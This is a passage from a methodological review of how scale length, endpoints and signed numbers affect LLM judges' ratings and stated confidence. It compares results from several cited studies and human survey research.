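Dai and Wang also checked whether temperature or wording explained the result. On MMLU, the efficiency gain was 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for LLaMA-4-Maverick at each of three temperatures. It was also 0.03 for GPT-5.2 when the prompt asked it to act as a well-calibrated forecaster or swapped the meanings of the two ends of the scale. These checks make greedy decoding and the exact wording unlikely explanations. They can't rule out an effect of the cut-offs, which stayed the same throughout.

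GPT-5.2 spread its replies much more evenly over the 0 to 20 scale than over 0 to 100, with an entropy of 2.85 bits compared with 1.48, and LLaMA-4-Maverick's entropy rose from 1.95 to 3.02 bits. This suggests a real benefit, because more varied confidence scores can carry more information, though some of the variety could be noise. On this evidence, 0 to 20 is a reasonable alternative to 0 to 100, but its advantage is probably small. The evidence against 0 to 5 is stronger, because that scale had the lowest meta-d′ for all seven models and the highest calibration error for all six models that have a calibration figure.

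### Seven points or 101

Some evidence favours longer scales for judges that rate texts. For *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten people rate each of 501 sentences for sentiment and fifteen people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity, all on a 1 to 7 scale. The average human rating of each sentence served as the reference. Ten reasoning models then rated the same sentences with three levels of prompt detail and four scales, which makes 120 judge designs for each task.

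They converted every score to the 1 to 7 range, then calculated the mean absolute error and the bias. Bias is the average signed difference between the judge's score and the human reference, so scores that are too high can cancel scores that are too low. The figures here are averages over judge designs, using the absolute value of each design's bias.

| Scale | Bias, sentiment | Bias, toxicity | Error, sentiment | Error, toxicity |
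|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–7 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0–1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0–100 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that more precise scales perform slightly better. They group the 0–1 and 0–100 scales, which have an average bias of 0.08 and an average error of 0.44, and compare them with the 1–7 and −3 to 3 scales, which average 0.15 and 0.55. Much of the gap in bias comes from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges overrated toxicity. The 1–7 scale alone has a bias of 0.10, barely worse than the precise scales, but its error of 0.51 is clearly higher.

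Rounding probably explains a good part of the remaining difference. The average of ten or fifteen human ratings can be 3.4, but a judge restricted to whole numbers must answer 3 or 4. If the human averages were spread evenly between whole numbers, even a perfect judge would be off by about 0.25 points per sentence. On the 0 to 100 scale, the judge can answer 40, which converts to exactly 3.4. Even if it used only multiples of five, the average rounding error would be about 0.075 points. The longer scale can therefore bring a judge's scores closer to the human averages even if the judge is no better at telling sentences apart.

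The experiment compares only 7-point and 101-point scales, so it can't show how many points are enough. The longer prompts illustrate the 0 to 1 scale with two decimal places, which gives it 101 possible values, the same number as 0 to 100. A scale with 11 or 21 points might have produced most of the gain.

### Why the best length differs

Toxicity is the only task in both experiments with human raters, and the results conflict. Agreement with the students was higher on 0 to 5 (0.862) than on 0 to 100 (0.834), but Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges had a lower error on 0 to 100 than on 1 to 7.

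The human scores used for comparison may explain this. The students changed scale along with the models, so their own habits on each scale affected how well the two agreed. In the other experiment, people always used seven points and only the judges changed scale. The students could also write fractions on the short scale, which avoided the rounding problem a judge has when it must give a whole number from 1 to 7.

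The measures also detect different faults. A constant shift in scores lowers absolute agreement but doesn't change the ranking. Coarse rounding raises the error for each item but may barely change the bias, as happened with the 1 to 7 scale. Dai and Wang's cut-offs register only whether confidence is above or below one point near the top, so they don't measure how well a scale separates answers at 40% from answers at 70%.

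A scale that works well for sentence ratings may not work well for confidence either. Most of the models' confidence scores fall near the top of the scale, where the choice between 18, 19 and 20 matters a lot. Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose sentences that ranged from harmless to offensive and from negative to positive, so their judges had reason to use much more of the scale. In these experiments, nobody tested a 0 to 20 scale against human ratings or a 1 to 7 scale for confidence.

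### How much the choice matters

Vaugrante and Hagendorff consider most judges reliable whichever design they use. Over all 240 combinations of task and design, the average bias was 0.11 points, less than 2% of the distance from 1 to 7. Only 7% of designs had a bias above 0.3 points. About two-thirds of the designs differed significantly from the human reference, but with more than 500 sentences even trivial differences can be statistically significant.

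That conclusion applies to averages over many sentences. For a single sentence, the mean error was 0.49 points, more than four times the bias. VADER, an older program that scores sentiment with a word list and rules, had a bias of 0.05, lower than the judges' average of 0.07 for sentiment, but its error per sentence was 1.18, compared with their 0.37. A researcher who wants the average sentiment of a collection might accept either VADER or the judges, but someone deciding what to do with individual comments should look at the error per sentence.

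Judges were also less dependable on toxicity than on sentiment. Bias was above 0.2 points in 32% of the toxicity designs and in only one of the 120 sentiment designs. Human raters agreed with one another less about toxicity, so their ratings are a less certain reference. The toxicity figures also exclude the most toxic sentences, which the researchers removed to protect the raters.

To isolate each choice, Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared pairs of designs that differed in only one respect. The figures are average differences in bias, in points on the 1 to 7 scale:

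| What changed | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without −3 to 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

They call the model the dominant source of variance, which is true for sentiment, but true for toxicity only when the −3 to 3 scale is left out. With that scale included, changing the scale had a larger average effect on toxicity than changing the model. Changing the scale alone moved one judge's bias by as much as 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range, but the largest shift among the other three scales was 0.29. The number of points therefore matters less than the 0.93-point shift suggests, if the scale has no negative half.

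Which judge looks best can still depend on the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three judges of sentiment on the seven-point scales, but came eighth to tenth out of ten on 0 to 100. Across the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, five models ranked first at least once for sentiment and six for toxicity. Many of these models performed similarly, so small changes could reorder them. Choosing a judge on one scale and using it on another is therefore risky.

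Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested the shortest possible scale, correct or incorrect. Their judges received 600 difficult questions, each with a reference answer and another model's answer, and on average 96.5% of their verdicts were right. This figure somewhat overstates their accuracy, because the researchers treated the judges' majority verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed. On the 47 answers the researchers had to settle by hand, accuracy was only 64.4%.

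Prompts with similar accuracy also led to different kinds of mistakes. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. A two-point scale removes the question of what a 7 means, but the judge still has to decide how strict to be.

### Choosing a length

When a question has a reference answer, marking responses as correct or incorrect is a sensible default. Developers should count the wrong answers the judge accepts separately from the correct answers it rejects, because overall accuracy can hide that a judge is too lenient.

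The evidence best supports a 0 to 100 scale for estimating how people on average would rate a text. A 0 to 1 scale with two decimal places did about as well. A 1 to 7 scale is nearly as good if only the average over a large collection matters. If people will rate some of the same items for comparison, it is simplest to have them and the model use the same scale, with fractions allowed. The 0 to 5 scale did well under those conditions, but its lead over 0 to 100 was too small to justify redoing existing human ratings on 0 to 100.

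For stated confidence, 0 to 20 is worth trying and 0 to 5 is best avoided. Before switching from 0 to 100, a developer can ask the model for its confidence on both scales for a few hundred questions with known answers and compare the AUROC. If the system will withhold answers below some confidence level, the developer should also withhold the same share of answers with each scale and compare how many wrong answers still get through. This avoids assuming that a confidence of 0.90 means the same thing on both scales.

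Longer scales help with ranking and selection because they produce fewer ties. The gain is modest because judges use few of the extra values. A developer who needs to pick the best 50 of 1,000 responses may still find dozens tied at the cut-off.

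## Where the scale starts and ends

A five-point scale can run from 0 to 4, from 1 to 5 or from 3 to 7. Only the labels differ, so a model that adapted to the scale would shift every score by the same amount and rank the texts in the same order. Fujinuma (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* by having small Llama and Qwen models rate the coherence of news summaries. The figures are rank correlations with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

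| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

No starting number was best for all three judges. On the 2 to 6 scale, the Llama models mostly wrote 4 and the Qwen models tended to write 2, and a judge that repeats one number can't rank summaries well. Fujinuma changed scores above the maximum to the maximum and unreadable replies to the minimum, which may have caused some of the differences. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the range reduced judges' overuse of particular numbers and sometimes improved their agreement with people.

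### Thirteen scales in one prompt

In the broadest test of a scale's endpoints, Kim and colleagues changed only the minimum and maximum in the prompt, keeping the question, answer, criteria and judge the same. Their eight benchmarks cover mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME), science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), instruction following (IFEval), and open-ended requests and writing (Arena-Hard, WildBench and WritingBench). In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and scored them.

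They compared each answer's normalized score with its score on the 0 to 5 scale. The table leaves out the four scales with negative numbers. The percentages come from the published counts for 2,284 answers to six of the benchmarks.

| Scale | More than 10 points from the 0–5 score | More than 20 points | Arena-Hard average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–5 | – | – | 97.4 |
| 0–10 | 9.6% | 3.9% | 93.3 |
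| 0–50 | 10.0% | 4.4% | 94.8 |
| 0–100 | 10.7% | 4.3% | 93.3 |
| 0–1000 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 93.9 |
| 0–1 | 15.6% | 5.7% | 94.9 |
| 3–15 | 15.7% | 6.3% | 94.3 |
| 0.3–0.7 | 19.4% | 7.5% | 88.3 |
| 0.74–1.48 | 24.0% | 6.5% | 89.9 |

Over all twelve comparisons, including the negative scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20.

The size of the distortion depends partly on which scale the researcher treats as normal, because about 10% of scores differed even between ordinary scales such as 0 to 5 and 0 to 100. The 0 to 5 scale is an unusual reference because the judge gave full marks on it so readily. On Arena-Hard, 28.8% of the scores given on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48 were more than 10 points away from the 0 to 5 score, but only 13.8% were that far from the 0 to 100 score.

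Kim and colleagues conclude that the scale matters more when the judge has to use its discretion, but their evidence depends heavily on how they grouped the benchmarks. On average, 19.9% of scores changed by more than 10 points on the four benchmarks they call judgement-intensive (Arena-Hard, IFEval, WildBench and WritingBench), compared with 11.8% on the four with checkable answers. A difference is plausible, since a judge with a reference answer can often give either full marks or none. However, IFEval had the highest rate, at 26.0%, even though a program can check whether its instructions were followed. Moving it to the other group would change the averages to 17.9% and 14.6%. Arena-Hard, which is open-ended, had a rate of only 9.9%, lower than every checkable benchmark except MATH-500.

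### Favourite numbers that miss the maximum

GPT-5-mini gave full marks to 78.9% of the answers on the 0 to 5 scale, so most of its scores depend on how it handles the top of the scale. Further tests, compared here with the 0 to 100 scale, changed the maximum score but kept the range narrow.

| Scale | Most common score | Share of scores | Normalized | More than 10 points from the 0–100 score | More than 20 points |
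|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6–7 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% | 11.3% |
| 6.2–7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% | 57.7% |
| 3–4 | 4.0 | 77.0% | 100 | 15.9% | 9.7% |
| 3.7–4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% | 22.7% |
| 1.3–2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% | 6.2% |

The first two rows show the problem most clearly. Both scales are one unit wide, and the judge gives 7.0 most often on both. That score is the maximum on the 6 to 7 scale, so it normalizes to 100, but it normalizes to only 80 on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale.

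The judge's assessment of the answers was probably no lower, but most of their scores fell by 20 points. The same conversion turns its most common score on the 3.7 to 4.7 scale, 4.6, into 90.

The 1.3 to 2.04 scale also has an odd maximum, but this has little effect on the scores. Kim and colleagues say in their main text that the judge often wrote 2.0, which becomes (2.0 − 1.3) / 0.74, or about 95 out of 100. Their appendix shows that 2.04 was the most common score, with a second peak at 2.0. A good answer therefore loses at most about 5 points.

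On scales ending at 2.85, 4.07 and 15.74, the most common score was also the exact maximum, so an odd maximum isn't enough to distort the scores. A preference for round numbers can explain why the judge wrote 7.0 instead of 7.2, but not why it wrote 4.6 instead of 4.7, since neither is rounder. Kim and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear. Telling the judge to give a perfect answer the maximum score greatly reduced the disagreement, which suggests that the original prompt didn't explain the top of the scale clearly enough.

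A small error in the number matters less on a wider scale. The share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from the score given on a 0 to 100 scale was 16.0% when the scale ran from 0.74 to 1.48, and 9.6% when it ran from 0.74 to 15.74.

Scores just below the maximum can't fully explain the drop, because weaker answers lost even more. When GPT-5-mini scored eight models' answers to Arena-Hard, changing the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 lowered the average for its own answers from 96.4 to 89.2 and the average for Llama-3.1-8B's from 42.3 to 30.0. Few of Llama's answers can have been near the maximum. The judge may have given mediocre answers 1.0, which converts to only 35 out of 100 on this scale, but the paper doesn't give the raw scores that would confirm this.

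Work on the internals of open-weight judges supports the idea that the distortion occurs after the model has formed its judgement. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) found a continuous judgement signal that passes through separate, fragile output stages for different formats. Their example compares a 1 to 5 rating with a true-or-false label, so it is still unclear whether the same explanation applies when the limits of a scale change.

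### Scores exactly on the cut-off

The rates of 59.2% and 81.5% may be less dramatic than they look, because the scores the judge gives most often fall exactly on the cut-offs that Kim and colleagues use. Suppose an answer scores 100 on the 0 to 100 scale and 4.6 on the 3.7 to 4.7 scale. The normalized scores are 100 and 90. Only a difference of *more* than 10 points counts as a disagreement, so in exact arithmetic this answer doesn't count.

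The difference probably does count as a disagreement, because computers store most decimals as close approximations. Standard double-precision arithmetic turns 4.6 on this scale into 89.99999999999994, so the difference is slightly more than 10. Likewise, 7.0 on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale comes out just below 80. On a 0 to 10 scale, however, a 9 becomes exactly 90 and doesn't count. This may explain why the Arena-Hard average fell by 4.1 points on the 0 to 10 scale although only 6.2% of the answers registered as disagreements.

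The appendix to the paper gives the "more than" rule as a formula but doesn't mention ties or rounding. The published figures suggest that ties did count. On the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, 58.5% of the scores were 7.0, or 80 after normalization. An 80 can't be more than 20 points below the other score, and it is more than 20 above only if that score is under 60. Without ties, nearly all the differences above 20 would therefore have to come from the other 41.5% of answers, yet the reported rate is 57.7%. (This check is approximate, because the rate is an average of six benchmarks and the share of 7.0s is for all answers together.)

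Rounding the scores before comparing them would probably have made the 57.7% rate far lower. It could have cut the 59.2% rate by as much as 33 percentage points, since 4.6 made up 32.9% of the scores on its scale. The 81.5% rate is more reliable, because a loss of 20 points is well past the cut-off of 10. The mechanism is therefore well supported, but the exact rates don't show accurately how large its effect is. A mean absolute difference would avoid the problem, but the paper gives one only for the 0.74 to 1.48 scale.

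### Variation between runs

A judge can also give different scores when the scale stays the same. Kim and colleagues report no repeat runs on an unchanged scale, so they can't separate this variation from the effect of the limits. They set the temperature to zero to reduce it, but that setting may not have applied to their main judge. According to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, only the default temperature of 1 is supported, and a reply there gives code for GPT-5-mini that omits the setting. Kim and colleagues used low reasoning effort, and *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) also notes that GPT models accept a temperature only when reasoning effort is "none".

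Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated verdicts at that setting flipped 2.8% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that repeated runs at zero were safe to treat as identical for structured questions but not for essays.

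*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives a rough idea of the effect such variation could have. One judge scored the same outputs ten times, and the average standard deviation was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the measure, for scores between 0 and 1. If the variation followed a bell curve, two runs would differ by more than 0.10 for about 10% to 19% of items, a range that includes the overall rate of 14.2% for different scales. However, the judges and tasks were different, and real scores take only a few values.

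Comparing ordinary scales gives a better limit on the effect of variation between runs. Scores on 0–5 and 0–10 differed by more than 10 points for 9.6% of answers, and that figure includes any such variation. Variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 24.0% on the 0.74 to 1.48 scale. It also tends to cancel out in an average, so it can't explain why the Arena-Hard average fell by 7.5 points over 500 answers.

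More seriously, GPT-5-mini's answers to MATH-500 average 86.5 on the 0 to 5 scale in the main results but 97.8 in the comparison of eight models, with GPT-5-mini as the judge both times. In the main experiment, no other scale moved a benchmark average that far from its 0 to 5 value. The researchers may have generated new answers for the second experiment, but they don't say so.

### Differences between judges and prompt languages

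Some judges adapt to unusual scale limits far better than others. Kim and colleagues had seventeen judges score GPT-5-mini's answers to GPQA and AIME on the 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48 scales. These are nine of the seventeen judges. AUROC measures how well a judge's scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Judge | AUROC | Scores that moved more than 10 points | More than 20 points | Mean absolute difference |
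|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 15.7% | 14.1% | 7.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 16.7% | 2.5% | 8.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7% | 3.3% | 6.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.916 | 51.1% | 10.2% | 10.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.879 | 51.6% | 45.1% | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 94.0% | 84.0% | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 99.1% | 92.6% | 56.5 |

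For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score moved by more than half the scale, far more than a near miss at the maximum could explain. The judge may have treated the scale as roughly 0 to 1 and written 0.9 for a good answer, which becomes 22. This is only a guess, because the paper gives no raw scores for the Llama models.

Kim and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable judges are generally steadier. The pattern holds at the extremes, but there are large exceptions. Llama-3.1-70B separates correct from incorrect answers better than Qwen3-8B, yet 94.0% of its scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 15.7% of Qwen3-8B's. The smallest of the three Qwen3 models was the steadiest. A developer who needs an unusual scale should test the particular judge rather than rely on its size or general ability.

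The language of the prompt also affects how much scores move. For English answers to Arena-Hard, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points on the 0.74 to 1.48 scale was 28.8% with an English prompt, 31.8% with a Japanese one, 53.8% with a Korean one and 63.8% with a Chinese one. The share was 25.0% when the judge scored Korean answers with an English prompt, so the increase seems to come from the language of the prompt, not that of the answers.

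These differences fit the explanation about missed maximums. Across four benchmarks, GPT-5-mini wrote the full 1.48 for 33.9% of English answers when the prompt was in English, 38.7% when it was in Japanese, 21.9% when it was in Korean and 14.3% when it was in Chinese. Prompt language had a much smaller effect on ordinary scales. For Arena-Hard on a scale of 0 to 100, the share was 6.6% with English prompts and 8.2% with Korean prompts.

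### Raising the lower end of a confidence scale

Confidence scores may react differently, because a model that writes 90 on a 0 to 100 scale may mean a 90% chance of being right. On a 60 to 100 scale, where 60 means no confidence, the same certainty should be written as 96. To test whether models make this adjustment, Dai and Wang raised the lower end of the scale in steps and stated in each prompt that the lowest number meant no confidence.

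The table shows metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, averaged over the six main models. The last two columns show the normalized values of 90 and 95, which are common replies from the models.

| Scale | Metacognitive efficiency | 90 becomes | 95 becomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–100 | 0.77 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| 20–100 | 0.76 | 0.875 | 0.938 |
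| 40–100 | 0.68 | 0.833 | 0.917 |
| 60–100 | 0.58 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| 0–97 | 0.75 | 0.928 | 0.979 |

Starting the scale at 20 made almost no difference, but starting it at 60 lowered efficiency in every model, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B.

The fixed cut-offs for high confidence, 0.90 and 0.95, could explain some of this drop. A reply of 95 is above the lower cut-off on the 0 to 100 scale but below it on the 60 to 100 scale. On the 40 to 100 scale, though, replies of 90, 95 and 100 fall on the same side of both cut-offs as they do on the 0 to 100 scale, so the drop there must come from the models giving different replies.

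On the 60 to 100 scale, the models apparently gave answers even closer to 100, as Dai and Wang report, and made fewer distinctions than before. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered about 12 points on the 0 to 100 scale but only about 3 on the 60 to 100 scale. Its expected calibration error doubled, from 0.08 to 0.16. If it had kept writing 95, its normalized confidence would have fallen to 0.875, closer to its accuracy of 81%, and the error should have shrunk.

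The small difference between 0–97 and 0–100 is much weaker evidence. Efficiency was 0.02 lower in all six models, and Dai and Wang take this as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor. But replies of 90 and 95, which exactly equal the 0.90 and 0.95 cut-offs on the 0–100 scale, exceed them when the maximum is 97. Efficiency could therefore change even if every reply stayed the same. Dai and Wang also report no significance test for this comparison.

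A 3 to 38 scale caused more obvious failures. The share of replies outside the permitted range ran from 8.6% for GPT-5.2 to 21.2% for Qwen3-30B. These figures are slightly low because they count only replies that miss the range by more than 5% of its width, which excludes a 39 but not a 40. Average efficiency fell to 0.57. Multiples of five still made up 58% to 68% of the replies, though they are only 7 of the 36 permitted values.

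Three wider scales with unusual limits (0–73, 7–79 and 14–86) did less damage. Average efficiency was about 0.69 or 0.70 on each, and between 1.8% and 6.5% of replies were out of range, compared with almost none on the 0 to 100 scale.

### Scales that people use

Developers use 0–1, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, but they have no obvious reason to choose 0.74–1.48, 6.2–7.2 or 3–38. Kim and colleagues describe such ranges as deliberately constructed variants, and the failure rates on them don't predict how often a model judging on an ordinary scale will go wrong. None of their thirteen main scales starts at 1, although 1–5 and 1–10 are common. Fujinuma's comparison of five-point scales is more relevant to those, but it covers only small models.

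When a judge writes 7 on a 0 to 10 scale, the score could reflect either its assessment of the answer or a tendency to write certain numbers. Comparing artificial scales such as 6–7 and 6.2–7.2 helps separate the two, because a judge that follows the limits should move its top score from 7.0 to 7.2. A developer can run the same test on a few dozen answers that deserve full marks. If the judge often scores them below an unusual maximum such as 7.2, its scores near the top of an ordinary scale may also partly reflect this tendency.

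Raised minimums are less artificial. Schools often treat 60 as the lowest passing grade, and psychologists commonly ask for confidence from 50% to 100% on questions with two options, because a pure guess is right half the time. Dai and Wang didn't test a scale from 50 to 100, but efficiency fell with minimums of both 40 and 60. Asking for confidence from 0 to 100, even on two-option questions, would be safer than expecting the model to spread its replies between 50 and 100.

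## What negative numbers do to a rating

People don't treat a scale from −5 to +5 as equivalent to one from 0 to 10, even though both have 11 whole numbers and normalization turns −5 and 0 into the same score. In 1988 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. Interviewers showed each person a ladder numbered either 0 to 10 or −5 to +5. Both ladders had the same end labels, "not at all successful" and "extremely successful".

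*Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports that 34% of people given a ladder numbered 0 to 10 chose a number from 0 to 5, while only 13% of those given a ladder numbered −5 to 5 chose one of the matching numbers from −5 to 0. On a common 0-to-10 scale, the average was 6.4 for the first ladder and 7.3 for the second.

### How people read a minus sign

One explanation is that people don't like to give themselves a negative score. The other is that the number changes what the label means. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success when it labels 0, but it suggests failure when it labels −5, and 0 then stands for the absence of success. Someone whose life has been unremarkable might therefore choose 2 on the scale that starts at 0 and 0 on the scale that starts at −5, which is equivalent to 5 on the first scale.

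The midpoint ratings support the second explanation, since 20% of people chose 5 but only 9% chose the matching 0. If people were only avoiding negative numbers, some of them should have chosen 0 instead, making it more popular than 5.

Two smaller experiments found the same pattern. When 101 students filled in an anonymous questionnaire, the signed scale raised their ratings of their own success from 5.96 to 7.38 and of their parents' success from 7.04 to 8.13. In the other, 22 students read someone else's rating of satisfaction with their health and guessed how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. The average guess was 1.0 visits if the rating was 1 out of 10, but 2.2 if it was −4, the matching number on the signed scale. This sample was tiny, but the students were judging someone else, so they had no reason to protect their own image. −4 also seems to make a worse impression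 than 1 on people who read raw scores.

*The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1994) reports the same pattern in ratings of six German politicians, which averaged 4.9 on the 0 to 10 scale and 5.6 on the signed one. The difference was similar by mail and by telephone, so people don't need to see the scale to react to its numbers. *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales* (Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad, 2007) describes two web surveys that varied the numbers and colours of scales. Numbering seven points from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 moved answers towards the positive end.

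Schwarz and colleagues advise researchers to match the numbers to the quality they want to measure. A scale that starts at zero suits a unipolar quality, which runs from absent to strong, as toxicity does. If the quality is bipolar, meaning that it runs between opposites such as negative and positive sentiment, zero should be in the middle of the scale.

### Sixteen scales and three tasks

Jo and colleagues tested whether language models react to the sign too. They used four scale lengths, each with and without negative numbers:

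| Number of points | Signed | Unsigned |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | −1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 1 to 5 |
| 11 | −5 to 5 | 0 to 10 |
| 21 | −10 to 10 | 0 to 20 |

There were sixteen scales in total, because each of these eight had a whole-number version and one that allowed decimals. Five models rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from US news, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. They used both a basic prompt and one that added a detailed rubric.

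To isolate the effect of negative numbers, the researchers compared the eight pairs of scales that differ only in sign. They report the mean absolute error between a text's two normalized scores, and the share of texts whose score moves to a different third of the normalized range.

Changing the sign moved scores by 0.085 on average and put 20.3% of texts in a different category. Changing the length moved scores further, by 0.098, but fewer texts (18.2%) changed category.

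The 20.3% is an average of very different results. About 40% of the toxicity ratings changed category with the sign, compared with about 13% of the ratings for political leaning and 8% of those for sentiment. These figures are inferred, because the paper gives only a range for each task. The sign affected toxicity ratings more than the length of the scale or the use of decimals did, so its figure is the top of the toxicity range. For the overall average to be 20.3%, its figures for the other two tasks, which are bipolar, must be at the bottom of their ranges, slightly below those for length and decimals.

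### Where "not toxic" goes

Suppose a judge decides that a comment isn't toxic at all and writes 0. On a 0 to 10 scale, that normalizes to 0. On a −5 to +5 scale it normalizes to 0.50, in the middle category. Every degree of toxicity then has to fit into the upper half of the scale:

| Judgement | 0 to 10 | Normalized | −5 to +5, with 0 as "not toxic" | Normalized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Not toxic | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
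| Slightly toxic | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Moderately toxic | 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Extremely toxic | 10 | 1.00 | 5 | 1.00 |

A normalized score of *t* on the first scale becomes 0.5 + *t*/2 on the second, so a comment falls in the high category once *t* is above one third. Sentiment ratings don't have this problem because zero already means neutral on the second scale. A neutral review scores 5 on the first scale and 0 on the second, and both normalize to 0.50.

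The toxicity scores are consistent with this explanation. On unsigned scales with decimals, the models put between 12% and 22% of comments in the high category, depending on the length of the scale. On signed scales with decimals, they put 47% to 52% there, even though the instructions in the prompt were to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity. Jo and colleagues conclude that models tend to treat 0, not the lowest number, as the threshold for "not toxic".

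However, the models can't have read zero this way every time. If they had, every comment outside the high category, or 78% to 88% of all comments, would have moved up one category. On scales with decimals, changing the sign affected an average of 24.4% of texts across the three tasks, so at most 73% of the toxicity comments could have changed category, even if no review or news sentence did. Perhaps the models gave plainly harmless comments a −5 and used positive numbers for anything mildly offensive.

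The sign had less effect on whole-number scales, where 16.3% of texts changed category. The prompts for those scales often labeled more of the numbers with words, which may have made misreading less likely.

Each human label for these comments is the share of annotators who called the comment toxic, not a rating of how toxic it is. A comment gets 0.9 if nine in ten annotators find it toxic, even if they all think it is mild. The labels therefore don't show which scale is more accurate, even though 43% of comments have labels in the high category, which looks closer to the results on the signed scales.

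### Toxicity from −3 to 3

Vaugrante and Hagendorff had human ratings of the degree of toxicity, so they could measure whether judges rated it too high or too low. Two of their scales, 1 to 7 and −3 to 3, have seven whole numbers each. On the −3 to 3 scale, judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to the 1 to 7 range. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was also 0.31, so practically every combination of judge and prompt overrated toxicity. On the 1 to 7 scale, the average size of the bias was 0.13. For sentiment, it was 0.08 on both scales.

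The proposed explanation is again that judges read zero on a centred scale as "neutral" rather than as a moderate amount. Here too, they can't have made this mistake consistently, because giving a harmless sentence 0 instead of −3 raises its converted score by 3 points, about ten times the average bias.

Longer prompts reduced the problem. The figures below follow from the published results with and without the −3 to 3 scale.

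| Prompt | Average bias on −3 to 3 | Judges that overrated toxicity by more than 0.2 points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic instruction | about 0.42 | 10 of 10 |
| More instructions and three examples | about 0.34 | 9 of 10 |
| Guidance on the scale's points and more examples | about 0.15 | 3 of 10 |

A judge's accuracy on other scales was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the signed scale. Claude Sonnet 5's average bias for toxicity was 0.06 points on the three unsigned scales, but 0.76 on the signed one with the basic prompt, the largest of any design.

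The rubric that Jo and colleagues added to their prompts had almost no effect on how much scores depended on the scale. The two results are compatible because the prompts added different information. The rubric described kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and asked for a score on each. The longest prompt in the other study explained what the numbers meant and showed sentences with their scores. More detail about toxicity won't necessarily clarify what zero means on the scale.

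### Negative scores for wrong answers

Kim and colleagues included four scales with negative numbers in their tests of answer quality, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The third column covers the same six benchmarks as before, and the last three columns show average scores out of 100.

| Scale | 0 normalizes to | Scores more than 10 points from the 0–5 score | AIME | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
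| 0 to 5 | 0 | – | 70.7 | 97.4 | 89.9 |
| 0 to 10 | 0 | 9.6% | 69.7 | 93.3 | 84.5 |
| −5 to 5 | 50 | 11.3% | 68.9 | 97.6 | 91.4 |
| −5 to 2 | 71 | 13.8% | 68.7 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 29 | 14.6% | 71.1 | 94.9 | 89.5 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 23 | 16.1% | 71.9 | 94.5 | 88.9 |

The judge must have given some answers negative scores here, because a 0 on the −5 to 2 scale converts to about 71 out of 100 and the average on AIME, a set of mathematics problems, was 68.7. A negative score makes more sense for a wrong answer than for a harmless comment, because correctness has a natural opposite.

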